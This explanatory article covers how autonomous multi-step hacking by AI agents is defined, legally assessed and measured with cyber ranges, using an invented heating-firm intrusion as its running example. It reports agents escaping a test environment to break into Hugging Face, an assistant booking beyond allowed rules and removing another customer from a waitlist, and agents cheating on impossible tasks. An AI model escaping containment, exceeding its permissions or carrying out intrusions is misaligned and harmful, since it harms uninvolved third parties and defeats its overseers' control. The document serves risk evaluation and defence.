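# Autonomous cyber-attacks by AI agents: how multi-step intrusions are tested, graded and judged for misuse risk

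## What is an autonomous intrusion by an AI agent?

An intrusion is a sequence of steps by which someone enters and uses a computer system without permission. It is autonomous when an AI agent chooses and carries out those steps without a person directing each one. Intruders have had automatic tools for decades, but the older tools follow fixed routines. A vulnerability scanner, for example, checks a website for known patterns of weakness and lists the matches, and a person then decides what to try. An agent can make that decision itself, try something on the part of the site that looks promising, read the result and change course. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, uses terms from robotics to distinguish automated systems such as scanners, which execute tasks laid down in advance, from autonomous systems, which adapt to situations their designers never programmed.

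The difference matters because an attack that needs a skilled person at every step can move only as fast as that person works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes human involvement as a bottleneck and says that removing it could let attackers work at much greater scale. AI developers and government institutes therefore test how much of an intrusion a new model can carry out on its own.

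### How an agent works through a task

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, the model can only write. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The tools may include a web browser, a command line, or the ordinary programs security staff use to inspect a network.

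An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and choose its next action. A plain chatbot has no such loop and does nothing after it answers until a person types again. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, describe how the loop works in their own test agent. A user assigns a goal, and the model writes a plan and one immediate action in words. The scaffold translates the words into a tool call, runs the tool and returns the output, including any error messages. The model reads the output, revises the plan and writes the next action, and the process repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

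A test result measures a model and its scaffold together, because an agent's performance depends heavily on the scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly built scaffolds for some models that brought out more hacking ability than pre-release tests had found.

Length also shapes a run. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text often shorter than a word, and a token budget caps how many the model may use in one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts all of the model's input, output and reasoning. The model rereads the record of the run at each turn, so the total climbs quickly. In the study's main experiments, once the record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary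 so that the run could continue even after the full record became too long for the model to take in. The study's hacking data come from runs capped at 50 million tokens for a small puzzle and 100 million for an attempt on a simulated network.

Budgets of that size affect the score. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A failure at a small budget may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also treat high-budget results as evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and low-budget results as evidence of what someone with little money could.

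### The stages of an intrusion

Security staff describe intrusions in the shared vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It lists 15 tactics, which are an attacker's reasons for doing something, such as wanting the password to an account. Eleven of them fit into six stages that follow the typical order of an intrusion.

| Stage | What the intruder has at the end of it | MITRE's tactics |
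|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Knowledge of where the target is exposed, and the means to attack it | Reconnaissance, Resource Development |
| First entry | A foothold inside the target's systems | Initial Access, Execution |
| Gaining higher privileges | Permissions or passwords that the foothold lacked | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access |
| Lateral movement | Reach into the machine or account that holds what the intruder wants | Discovery, Lateral Movement |
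| Taking data | Copies of the data outside the target's control | Collection, Exfiltration |
| Acting on it | An effect on the target or on other people | Impact |

The remaining four tactics (Persistence, Stealth, Defense Impairment, and Command and Control) support the intrusion throughout. An intruder uses them to keep its foothold, avoid detection, interfere with the defenders' monitoring, and communicate with the machines it has taken over.

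The middle stages exist because intruders rarely get everything they need from first entry. *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that an intruder can often enter a network and look around with an ordinary account but needs higher permissions to achieve their goal. The target is also usually not on the first machine. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network, and MITRE notes that an intruder often has to explore the network to find the target and then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. Real intrusions also skip stages and return to earlier ones. For example, an intruder who starts with an administrator's stolen password has little need for the third stage.

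The running example from here on is an invented case. A firm with 200 employees installs and services heating systems. Years ago it set up a website, the supplier portal, where suppliers upload invoices. The employee who looked after the portal has left, and nobody has updated it since. A man with a grudge against the firm starts an AI agent and gives it one goal, to get the firm's customer records and use them to embarrass the firm.

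The agent searches the firm's internet-facing systems and finds the portal. It gets in with an account that can see little besides invoices. It then gains administrator rights on the machine that runs the portal, where it finds credentials for other parts of the firm's network. It uses these to get into the mail system and take over the mailbox of an employee in the accounts department. From her account it reaches the customer database and copies the records to a machine outside the firm. Finally, it emails customers and suppliers in the employee's name and posts the customer records on a public website.

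Unauthorised access means using a system, account or data without the permission of whoever controls it. Here it begins at the portal and recurs with every further machine and account, while the emails and the publication come only at the end. "Acting on it" covers more here than MITRE's term Impact, which MITRE defines as an attempt to manipulate, interrupt or destroy the target's systems and data. Posting the records does none of that, and the firm's computers still work as before.

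Definitions differ on how much of this sequence counts as an autonomous intrusion. Luo and colleagues consider autonomous penetration complete when the agent has full control of one remote server. In the invented firm, that server is the machine behind the portal, and the agent would not yet have reached the mailbox or the customer records. The researchers call their measure a first step because an attack with serious consequences would also need the later stages. A headline figure for "autonomous hacking" can refer to either this shorter sequence or the full one, which is much harder to complete and much more harmful.

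### Degrees of autonomy

Most ways of using AI in a cyber-attack still leave work for the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars to define six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. The first two involve no AI. At Level 0 a person works without tools, which rarely happens, and at Level 1 tools carry out commands while the person makes every decision. At Level 2 a model suggests a plan and writes code, but the attacker carries out each action. At Level 3 an agent runs whole attack sequences in well-defined situations, and the attacker takes over when something unexpected comes up, such as a portal that behaves unlike any other. At Level 4 the agent handles the whole attack with little intervention, though a person still supervises, and at Level 5 no step involves a human.

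*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar scale, from AI as a tool, through AI as a collaborator, to a fully autonomous agent. It adds that most systems people call agents are not fully autonomous.

Placing a system on these scales is harder than it looks because people measure human involvement in different ways. Mayoral-Vilches counts decision points. He treats anyone who can veto the result as part of the system, which is therefore not at Level 5. His main example is XBOW, an AI-driven tool that reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. XBOW's makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. The alternative is to measure how much of the work people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case from November 2025 in which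 an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

Suppose the agent in the invented firm does everything up to the last stage, then waits for the man to approve publishing the records. It is not fully autonomous by the strict count, but by the labour count it has done nearly all the work, and the remaining step takes no skill. The labour count is more informative for judging what a malicious person could do, since a man who wants the records online will approve. The veto matters much more when the person in charge never wanted an intrusion, because that person could refuse and stop it.

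How much of an intrusion an agent carries out itself also depends on what it is told at the start. If it is told about the neglected portal, the first stage has already been done for it. Luo and colleagues told their agents nothing about the target server except its network address, and they criticise earlier tests that also supplied the names and versions of the software, hints about the way in, or even a route to follow.

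Claims about the top of the autonomy scale quickly become outdated. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches wrote that no Level 5 system existed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, reported no known real-world attack that AI had carried out from end to end. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). People had set the test and lowered the models' safeguards for it, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents chose it as a likely place to find the test's solution.

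### Ability, tendency and added harm

The Hugging Face case and the man with the grudge raise different questions about a model, so researchers distinguish between three terms.

Capability is what a model can do when somebody directs it to. Testers measure it with capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that an agent solves by finding a hidden string called the flag. They also use cyber ranges, simulated networks of several machines in which an agent can attempt a whole intrusion, usually along a planted route, which the builders deliberately included to lead to the goal. The completion rate is the share of runs that reach the final objective. Testers gauge a task's difficulty with a human-time estimate, which is how long a skilled person would need to complete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model may score too high because its training data contained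 the test, or too low because the testers failed to draw out what it could do.

Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. The security company Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior When AI Agents Become Offensive Threat Actors* distinguishes two dangers of placing an agent inside a company's network: an outsider may take control of the agent and turn it on the company, or the agent may itself decide on hostile actions. Only the second concerns propensity. It can show in everyday tasks. Tuquero reports that in August 2026 a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class, and the assistant booked classes weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow and removed another customer from a waiting list. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer told Tuquero that such behavior arises partly because developers train some agents to be highly persistent, and an agent with an impossible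 task may then look for a way to cheat.

Uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have some baseline, such as only an internet connection. Uplift depends as much on the person as on the model. An agent saves a practised intruder a few days, but it may allow someone who has never broken into a system to carry out an attack they could not have managed without it. A high completion rate on a cyber range does not measure this difference.

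The intrusion at the heating firm, as described above, was misuse, meaning that a person deliberately used an AI system to cause harm. How likely such cases are depends on capability, uplift and which models an attacker can get. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks harmful hacking requests. But an attacker can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on his own computer with no company monitoring him.

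The same intrusion could also happen without anyone intending it. One of the firm's suppliers might use an agent to chase unpaid invoices. When the portal rejects an upload, the agent, still pursuing payment, goes in through the same weakness, reaches the same mailbox and sends a payment approval in the employee's name. This is an unsanctioned action, meaning an act by an agent outside the scope its operators intended. Its likelihood depends on both the agent's capability and its propensity to act this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate classes of risk.

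A single event can belong to both classes. If the man had asked only for a private copy of the customer records and the agent had also posted them publicly, the theft would be misuse and the publication would be an unsanctioned action.

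## Why do unauthorised access, emails and publication matter so much?

The agent did most of the harm to the heating firm by using systems without permission, sending emails in an employee's name and publishing the customer records. The unauthorised access made the other two actions possible, and it is usually the point at which an intrusion becomes a crime. The emails spread the attack to people outside the firm, and publishing the records made the damage permanent. These actions require very different levels of skill, and a score for hacking ability mostly reflects how well an agent gains access.

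### Access as the step the others need

The agent had to control the employee's mailbox before it could send emails from it, and it had to gain access to the records before it could post them. This is why unauthorised access concerns Luo and colleagues, a team with members from Fudan University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. They start from the idea of a red line, a limit that AI systems must never cross, and cite a consensus statement by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others. The red line here is an AI system carrying out, on its own, a cyberattack that could cause substantial real-world harm. An attacker often needs control of a remote system before causing harm on that scale, so the researchers treat autonomous penetration as a core part of the red-line scenario. They add that an agent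 with a foothold could look for neighbouring machines and might install a copy of itself on each, like a computer worm.

Their argument does not mean that an agent has crossed the red line once it can break into a server. Some attacks also need no access at all. A denial-of-service attack, for example, floods a website with traffic from outside until it stops responding. But an agent that can't break in can steal private records only if somebody gives it a password, so skill at gaining access is a sensible early warning for attacks like the one on the heating firm.

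Criminal law also concentrates on access. Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits the basic offence if they make a computer perform any function intending to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. They need not target a particular file or machine, or damage anything. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, similarly makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which would probably include a portal that takes invoices from suppliers.

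| Offence | What a prosecutor must show | Longest prison term, first conviction |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 1 | Intent to get at a program or data, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | 2 years |
| UK, section 2 | The same, with intent to commit or assist a serious further offence | 5 years |
| UK, section 3 | An act known to be unauthorised, with intent to impair a computer or its data, or recklessness about doing so | 10 years |
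| UK, section 3ZA | An act known to be unauthorised that causes or risks serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, with intent or recklessness | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| US, subsection (a)(2) | Intentional access without or beyond authorisation that obtains information | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain, to further another wrong, or for information worth over $5,000 |
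| US, subsection (a)(7) | A threat to a computer or to the confidentiality of its data, with intent to extort | 5 years |

Under these definitions, the man with the grudge has committed the basic offence by the time his agent enters the portal. If he meant from the start to blackmail the firm, he could face the section 2 charge even if he never sent a threat. Prosecutors need not prove that the further offence took place, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance for England and Wales.

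### When the operator did not intend the intrusion

These offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and an agent's operator may not have had that knowledge or intent. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird considers three situations under the US Act. When a user tells an agent to hack, as the man with the grudge did, the user's intent is enough, and a court would probably treat the agent as a tool. The firm notes that a White House order of June 2026 told the Justice Department to prioritise enforcing existing cybercrime law against such intrusions.

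The supplier with the unpaid invoice is a harder case. If it told its agent to get the money by any means available, a court might ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. Deliberately avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge, under the doctrine of wilful blindness, so a supplier that suspected the truth and chose not to look would be at risk. If the supplier gave an ordinary instruction and had no warning, prosecutors might find that the access was unauthorised but that nobody had the required state of mind.

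As of July 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the US Act for autonomous hacking by an agent, but courts have begun to deal with agents in civil disputes. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with passwords the customers had supplied. The court granted a preliminary injunction, relying heavily on the allegation that the access continued after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission, and much less on whether a person had directed each visit. The injunction was on hold pending an appeal when Alston & Bird wrote, so the reasoning may not survive. If it does, a supplier whose agent kept entering the portal after the heating firm had told it to stop would be in a much weaker position.

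British law has the same difficulty. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that recklessness about authority is not enough for the basic offence. Even under section 3, where recklessness about the damage is enough, the person must know that the act itself is unauthorised. Partial permission adds a further complication, because the supplier's agent has a legitimate account for uploading invoices, much as an employee has one at work. In a case about an employee who looked up client accounts outside her authority, the House of Lords held that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority.

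These laws are therefore better suited to misuse than to unsanctioned actions. The heating firm suffers the same harm either way, so a risk assessment should count the access even if no court could convict anyone.

### Harmless access and authorised access

Access alone seems to deserve less weight, because someone could enter a system, look around and leave without hurting anybody. The maximum sentences partly support this, since they rise steeply when an intruder intends to do something further. Courts also distinguish possible harm from actual harm. Charles Brown got into 83 bank accounts. Both sides put the potential loss at just over £200,000, but nobody lost money. The Court of Appeal reduced his total sentence from three years to two. It accepted that the potential loss made the offence worse, but not that it should determine the value of the fraud.

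A victim can rarely tell harmless access from harmful access. If the heating firm finds that a stranger has used its portal, it does not know whether the intruder copied anything or left a way back in. It has to investigate, change passwords and perhaps take the portal offline. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the reasonable cost of this response counts as a loss, and a victim whose losses reach $5,000 within a year can sue. Facebook spent $200,000 responding to an intrusion by Glen Mangham, but he also changed how several programs worked, so that figure is a poor guide to the cost of access alone.

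Security professionals raise a different problem, because they need the same skills as intruders. A company that wants to know whether its portal is safe may hire penetration testers to break in and report how they did it. An agent that is good at gaining access would help them too. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person neither has the right to control access nor has permission from someone who does. The steps a tester is paid to take against the heating firm's portal would therefore be a crime without the firm's consent.

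Skill at gaining access is therefore no evidence of a bad purpose, and a model that scores high on a hacking test can help defenders as well as attackers. But the skill is as useful to the man with the grudge, who does not care that he lacks consent, as it is to a tester. The model's developer cannot easily tell the two apart, because either can claim to own the portal.

Consent cannot settle every honest case, because a researcher who enters a criminal's network can hardly ask the criminal for permission. One British researcher told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that they had done this during an investigation and then raised it with a senior police officer. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account even though the Computer Misuse Act contains no defence for such work. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech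 commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* calls for the government's planned National Security Bill to include a clear statutory defence for good-faith research.

The testers' argument is weaker for emails and publication. With a client's agreement, a tester may send deceptive emails to the client's own staff to see who falls for them. But no ordinary test requires writing to the client's customers under a false name or posting the customers' records online.

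### Emails in someone else's name

The intrusion had affected only the firm's own machines until the emails went out to customers and suppliers, who had no part in running the portal and no way to protect it. The messages came from the employee's real mailbox, so the usual advice to check the sender's address would not have helped. Some may have appeared as replies in conversations that the recipients had started.

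Each recipient who believes such a message can suffer a separate loss. A supplier might send money to a new bank account, or a customer might type a password into a fake website. If a supplier gives away a password, the agent may also get into the supplier's network and could repeat the whole sequence there. The heating firm can repair its own systems, but it cannot undo what other people did because they trusted it. The employee suffers too, because every record of the emails points to her.

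Criminals already make money from this kind of trust. In business email compromise, they take over or imitate a company's mailbox to trick someone, often into making a payment. Google DeepMind's study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including attempts to make these scam messages more persuasive.

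A false identity can also make the offence more serious. In *Zezev and Yarimaka* (2002), the High Court held that causing a computer to record information as coming from one person when it came from another impairs the reliability of the data, which is one of the harms in section 3. The same reasoning would seem to cover an email that the agent sent as the employee, which would raise the maximum sentence from two years to ten.

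### Publication and the threat of it

The firm can restore deleted files from a backup, change stolen passwords and write to its suppliers to correct a false email. It cannot undo the publication of customer records, because anyone who downloaded them still has them even if the website hosting them takes them down. Most of the people affected are customers, who cannot change their home address as easily as a password. A list of past service visits might also show when a house is usually empty.

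Because publication is permanent, an intruder can make money by threatening to publish stolen data. The intruder shows the victim a sample and demands payment to keep the rest private. Backups don't protect against this, because the victim still has its own data and is paying to keep the intruder's copy secret. Even after paying, the victim has only the intruder's promise not to publish, since the intruder keeps the file.

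The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act directly covers this form of extortion by making it an offence to threaten the confidentiality of stolen information. It applies less obviously to the publication itself, because it defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and posting a copy of the customer records affects neither. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 partly covers such publication through a separate offence of disclosing personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. Recklessness is enough, so an operator could be guilty without intending the disclosure.

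A threat of this kind can require almost no technical skill. Gareth Crosskey, 19, got into the Facebook account of an actress's stepfather, who was also her manager, by persuading Facebook's staff to give him the password. He offered magazines information about the actress, then told the stepfather that he had access to her private emails and invited him to discuss what would prevent further damage. The Court of Appeal reduced his sentence to eight months because of his youth, his remorse and the short period involved, but called the harm to the two victims a seriously aggravating feature.

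### Difficulty and harm

A hacking test would have given Crosskey a very low score. The same mismatch appears in the attack on the heating firm. Suppose a skilled intruder would need ten working days to get from the portal to the customer database, and ten minutes to post the records. Posting would then take about 0.2 per cent of the total time (10 of 4,810 minutes, counting eight-hour days). A capability score that weighted each step by the time a human would need would hardly change if the agent failed to post anything. But if the agent did post the records, anyone could see the customers' details, instead of only one man.

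AI does not necessarily make posting the file more dangerous, since the man could have posted it himself and an agent saves him only ten minutes. The agent matters more for the ten days of skilled work, which he could not have done alone. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare expertise. Finding a previously unknown flaw in a program, for example, can take an expert months, and costs like these have largely kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. If AI does much of that work, many more people can afford to carry out complex attacks.

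To find out which stages of an attack are expensive, the researchers chose 13 attacks since 2010 that had exceptionally high impact. Ten offensive-security experts from Google estimated the days of work and direct expenses a Google specialist of median skill would need at each of seven stages to repeat each attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost. On average, preparing the means of attack, such as malicious software, made up 36 per cent and gathering information about the target 19 per cent. The final stage, in which attackers carry out their goal, made up 17.6 per cent.

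The figure for the final stage depends heavily on a single case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. Without it, the share falls to 11 per cent and the average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The stage also includes work such as copying data out of the network, and the researchers give no separate cost for publication. The 13 cases were far larger than an attack on a neglected supplier portal. In the major data breaches among them, which most closely resemble the heating firm's case, the bottlenecks were more evenly spread across the stages.

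The framework takes account of harm at an earlier point, when the researchers chose which types of attack to study. They considered how severe and how common each type is, and how much AI might help. Within each type, they looked for the bottlenecks and selected graded hacking challenges to match. This is a reasonable way to find where AI changes which attacks are practical, but it is little help in estimating how much damage follows once attackers are in.

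Emails fall between access and publication. Sending a message takes no skill, but writing hundreds of convincing ones, each suited to its recipient and to the employee's style, used to take a person days. Rodriguez and colleagues list sophisticated social engineering, the manipulation of people into helping an attacker, among the stages that have held attackers back because of the resources they require. AI can also save labour just before publication. Rodriguez and colleagues' examples of real use include attempts to identify sensitive documents in large stores of data. The man might not have had the patience to read thousands of customer records, but an agent could pick out the most embarrassing ones for him.

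If the agent refused to post the records, the man would do it himself, but nobody would finish the job for the supplier's agent. If that agent gets into the employee's mailbox but stops before sending the payment approval, the firm must investigate an intrusion but has no false payment to recover.

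## How is a multi-step hacking test built and scored?

An agent that stops at an employee's mailbox does less damage than one that goes on to the customer database, so testers need to know where agents stop. Early tests rarely showed this, because most were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to find a single hidden string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions for human hackers. The agent gets a description of the task, some files and often the address of a small server with a deliberate weakness. A program can mark the agent's answer by comparing it with the correct flag, giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

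Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into questions that lead up to the flag, so that agents could get credit for partial progress. In one example, an agent got one of five questions wrong but still found the flag, so it scored 0.8 on the questions and 1 on the task. They kept a separate score for agents that worked without the questions, because the questions reveal part of the solution.

### What single puzzles leave out

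If testers turned the heating firm's case into a capture-the-flag task, they would probably build only the supplier portal and hide a flag on the machine that runs it. An agent that found the flag would show that it could take over that machine. The testers still would not know whether it would then use the credentials it found there or spend the rest of the run examining an irrelevant device, such as a printer.

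*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes several gaps in AISI's first tests. A typical task has a few Linux machines that can all reach one another, with little to mislead the agent and nobody watching for intruders. Exploring a large network is tedious, so designers leave it out of puzzles that people solve for fun, but Ghanem thinks it is probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring. People who solve these puzzles also publish their solutions online, where a model may have read them during training.

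An agent that is good at each separate skill may still fail when it has to use them in sequence. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ends the run, it will complete a 32-step test in about 19 per cent of attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). In real runs, an agent can try again after a mistake, which improves its chances, but it can also carry a wrong assumption from one step into many later ones.

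*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect within single runs. Agents had to take over three machines in order, and could reach each later machine only from the one before. Depending on the model, agents failed to take all three in 24.5 to 47 per cent of the runs where they had taken the first. A test that ended at the first machine would have counted those runs as successes.

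### The network

AISI's main test of a whole attack is The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route built into the range has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how an unfamiliar program functions. McFadyen and colleagues use "milestone" for both the nine groups and the 32 individual steps, so readers have to check which one a score refers to.

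According to Ghanem, AISI builds its ranges by running many virtual machines, which are software imitations of complete computers, on a few powerful servers. This lets the builders mix operating systems and put firewalls between parts of the network. They also give the network a consistent story, so a document on one machine might contain clues about the layout of another part. Ghanem says programs that assemble ranges automatically tend to lose this consistency. But building by hand is slow, and the people who know how to do it are usually busy defending real networks. As of its spring 2026 tests, AISI had only two ranges, Cooling Tower (a seven-step attack on an industrial control system) and The Last Ones.

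With so few networks, a score may depend on the peculiarities of one of them. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight networks with 156 machines in total. Of these machines, 43 are part of an attack route and 113 are decoys. Most machines in a real company are also useless to an intruder, and experienced penetration testers learn to skip them. Liu and colleagues found that agents used many of their steps on machines with no weakness to exploit. A separate set of tasks, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, tests how well agents get in from outside.

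Jiang and colleagues built RangeFactory, a system that automates the construction of these tests. It starts with 239 known vulnerabilities, each in its own small test environment. An AI agent attacks each vulnerability and records what an intruder gains from it. The system then looks for sets of three in which each attack provides what the next one needs. For example, a flaw that only lets an intruder read files cannot lead to an attack that requires running programs. The system places the three vulnerabilities in a simulated company network, and another agent, given instructions for each vulnerability, attempts the whole chain. If the agent cannot complete it, the system rejects the network.

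RangeFactory examined 23,789 combinations, built 1,840 networks and kept 1,148. These contain only 287 different attack chains, because each chain appears in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. This helps isolate the effect of network size. The extra machines mostly slowed the agents down. From the smallest network to the largest, the share of successful attacks fell by about 10 percentage points for every model, while the typical number of actions rose by 51 to 74 per cent.

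A drawback of the final check is that it excludes some workable attacks, because it keeps only those that an AI agent has already completed with instructions. When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12 of them. The missing attacks are likely to be among the harder ones.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, still a working draft, starts from real incidents. Irregular identifies the attackers' decisions and what each depended on, then arranges these in an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to a goal and the conditions for each. In the heating firm's case, one branch might lead to the customer database through the employee's account and another through an administrator's password. The agent would have to see which branch its current access made possible, and change course if that branch failed. Irregular tests single skills, one branch of a tree,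 and a full campaign with several possible routes. It has found that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors, although the draft gives no figures.

Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training, but this also means outsiders cannot check them. Liu and colleagues published theirs, so other researchers can repeat the tests, but future models may have seen the networks in training.

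The Last Ones has no defenders, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model, developed by Anthropic, can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks have defences, including anti-virus software, decoy services that reveal an intruder, and a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI has said it is building some.

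The table compares the three tests whose builders have published the most detail.

| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange (network tasks) | RangeFactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1 | 8 | 1,148, from 287 attack chains |
| Starting position | Access to the internal network | Address of an entry point | Address of an entry point |
| Objective | Steal data from a protected database | Take over as much of the network as possible | Reach three hidden objectives in order |
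| Limit on each run | 100 million tokens | 500 steps and two hours | 300 turns and one hour |
| Attempts per model | Usually 5 or 10 at the full budget | 3 on each network | 1 on each network at each level of hints |

### Starting position and objective

An agent in The Last Ones starts with access to the internal network. Ghanem explains that attackers have many ways to get that far, and AISI wanted to know what an agent could do next. In the heating firm example, the agent would start with an account on the portal's machine. A high score would be bad news for the firm if somebody had already broken in, but it would not show that the agent could break in itself.

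Jiang and colleagues start their agents outside the network with only an address, so the agents have to break into the first machine before they can attempt the rest. Liu and colleagues also provide an entry address. Neither test covers the beginning of an attack, when an intruder chooses a victim and finds out which of its systems face the internet.

The objective determines what counts as finishing. In The Last Ones it is a particular theft, while Liu and colleagues ask the agent to take over as many machines as it can. An agent that went straight to the customer database would do well on the first objective but poorly on the second. The man with the grudge would want only the customer records, so a specific objective is closer to his attack. A broad objective is closer to an attack by an extortion gang that wants to shut down a whole company.

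Ghanem recommends measuring whether the agent achieved a real effect, such as moving data out of the network or changing the behaviour of a simulated industrial machine. Finding a hidden string is only a proxy for such effects, because an agent might read the string from a database but be unable to get a million customer records past the firewall.

### Hints

Liu et al. and Jiang et al. each tested agents with three levels of information. At the lowest level, an agent gets little more than an address. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest identifies the weaknesses along the route. At that highest level, Jiang et al. also supply any passwords the agent needs.

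In Jiang and colleagues' test, the best model, Kimi-K3, completed 15.4 per cent of the attacks with the least information, 20.1 per cent with the map and 55.7 per cent with the most information. The map made little difference, so the agents' main difficulty was probably finding the weaknesses. They could often complete the attack once they knew what to look for. However, the weaknesses were all public, and the models may have recognised their names from training.

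The amount of information an agent receives also affects which results can be compared. Jiang and colleagues' main result, 55.7 per cent for Kimi-K3 on RangeFactory's networks, comes from runs with the most hints. Liu and colleagues' main result on their own networks, 31.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, comes from runs with the fewest, and it rose to 46.3 per cent with the most. The gap between 55.7 and 31.7 per cent therefore does not show that Kimi-K3 is the better hacker or that RangeFactory's networks are easier.

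An attacker may have any of these levels of information. The man with the grudge knows only the firm's name. A former employee would know the layout of the network, and someone who had bought a report on the firm's weaknesses would have close to the highest level of hints.

### Tools and refusals

AISI's agents use a standard scaffold and work with Kali Linux, a free operating system that includes common penetration-testing programs, plus some additional security tools. Jiang and colleagues likewise give every model the same tools and interface, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. Liu and colleagues pair each model with its maker's own scaffold where one exists. Their scores are closer to what the makers' customers would get, but a model may score higher because its scaffold is better.

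Some models refuse to take part, and studies score these refusals differently. In Liu and colleagues' network tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped for safety reasons in 12 runs, which the researchers left out of its success rate. Jiang and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. Leaving refusals out better shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while counting them as failures better reflects what an attacker would get from the public version.

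AISI avoids much of this problem by having developers turn off their cyber classifiers for the tests. It says the aim is to measure a model's maximum capability. It has also usually let agents use the internet during the tests, which makes it harder to keep the agents away from real systems.

### Limits on a run

A low token budget can completely hide an agent's ability. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete it. Agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, so a capped test underestimates them most on long attacks, which are the most important ones to measure.

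Attackers can also easily improve an agent's performance by giving it a larger token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which introduced The Last Ones, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no extra technical skill from the operator. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models' scores on The Last Ones were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so those three scores are best read as minimums.

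Liu and colleagues limit the number of steps and the time instead. A time limit penalises slow models, including those that are slow only because their provider's servers are busy. One model they tested, GLM-5.1, spent an average of 111 of the 120 minutes allowed on each network, so some of its runs might have got further with another hour.

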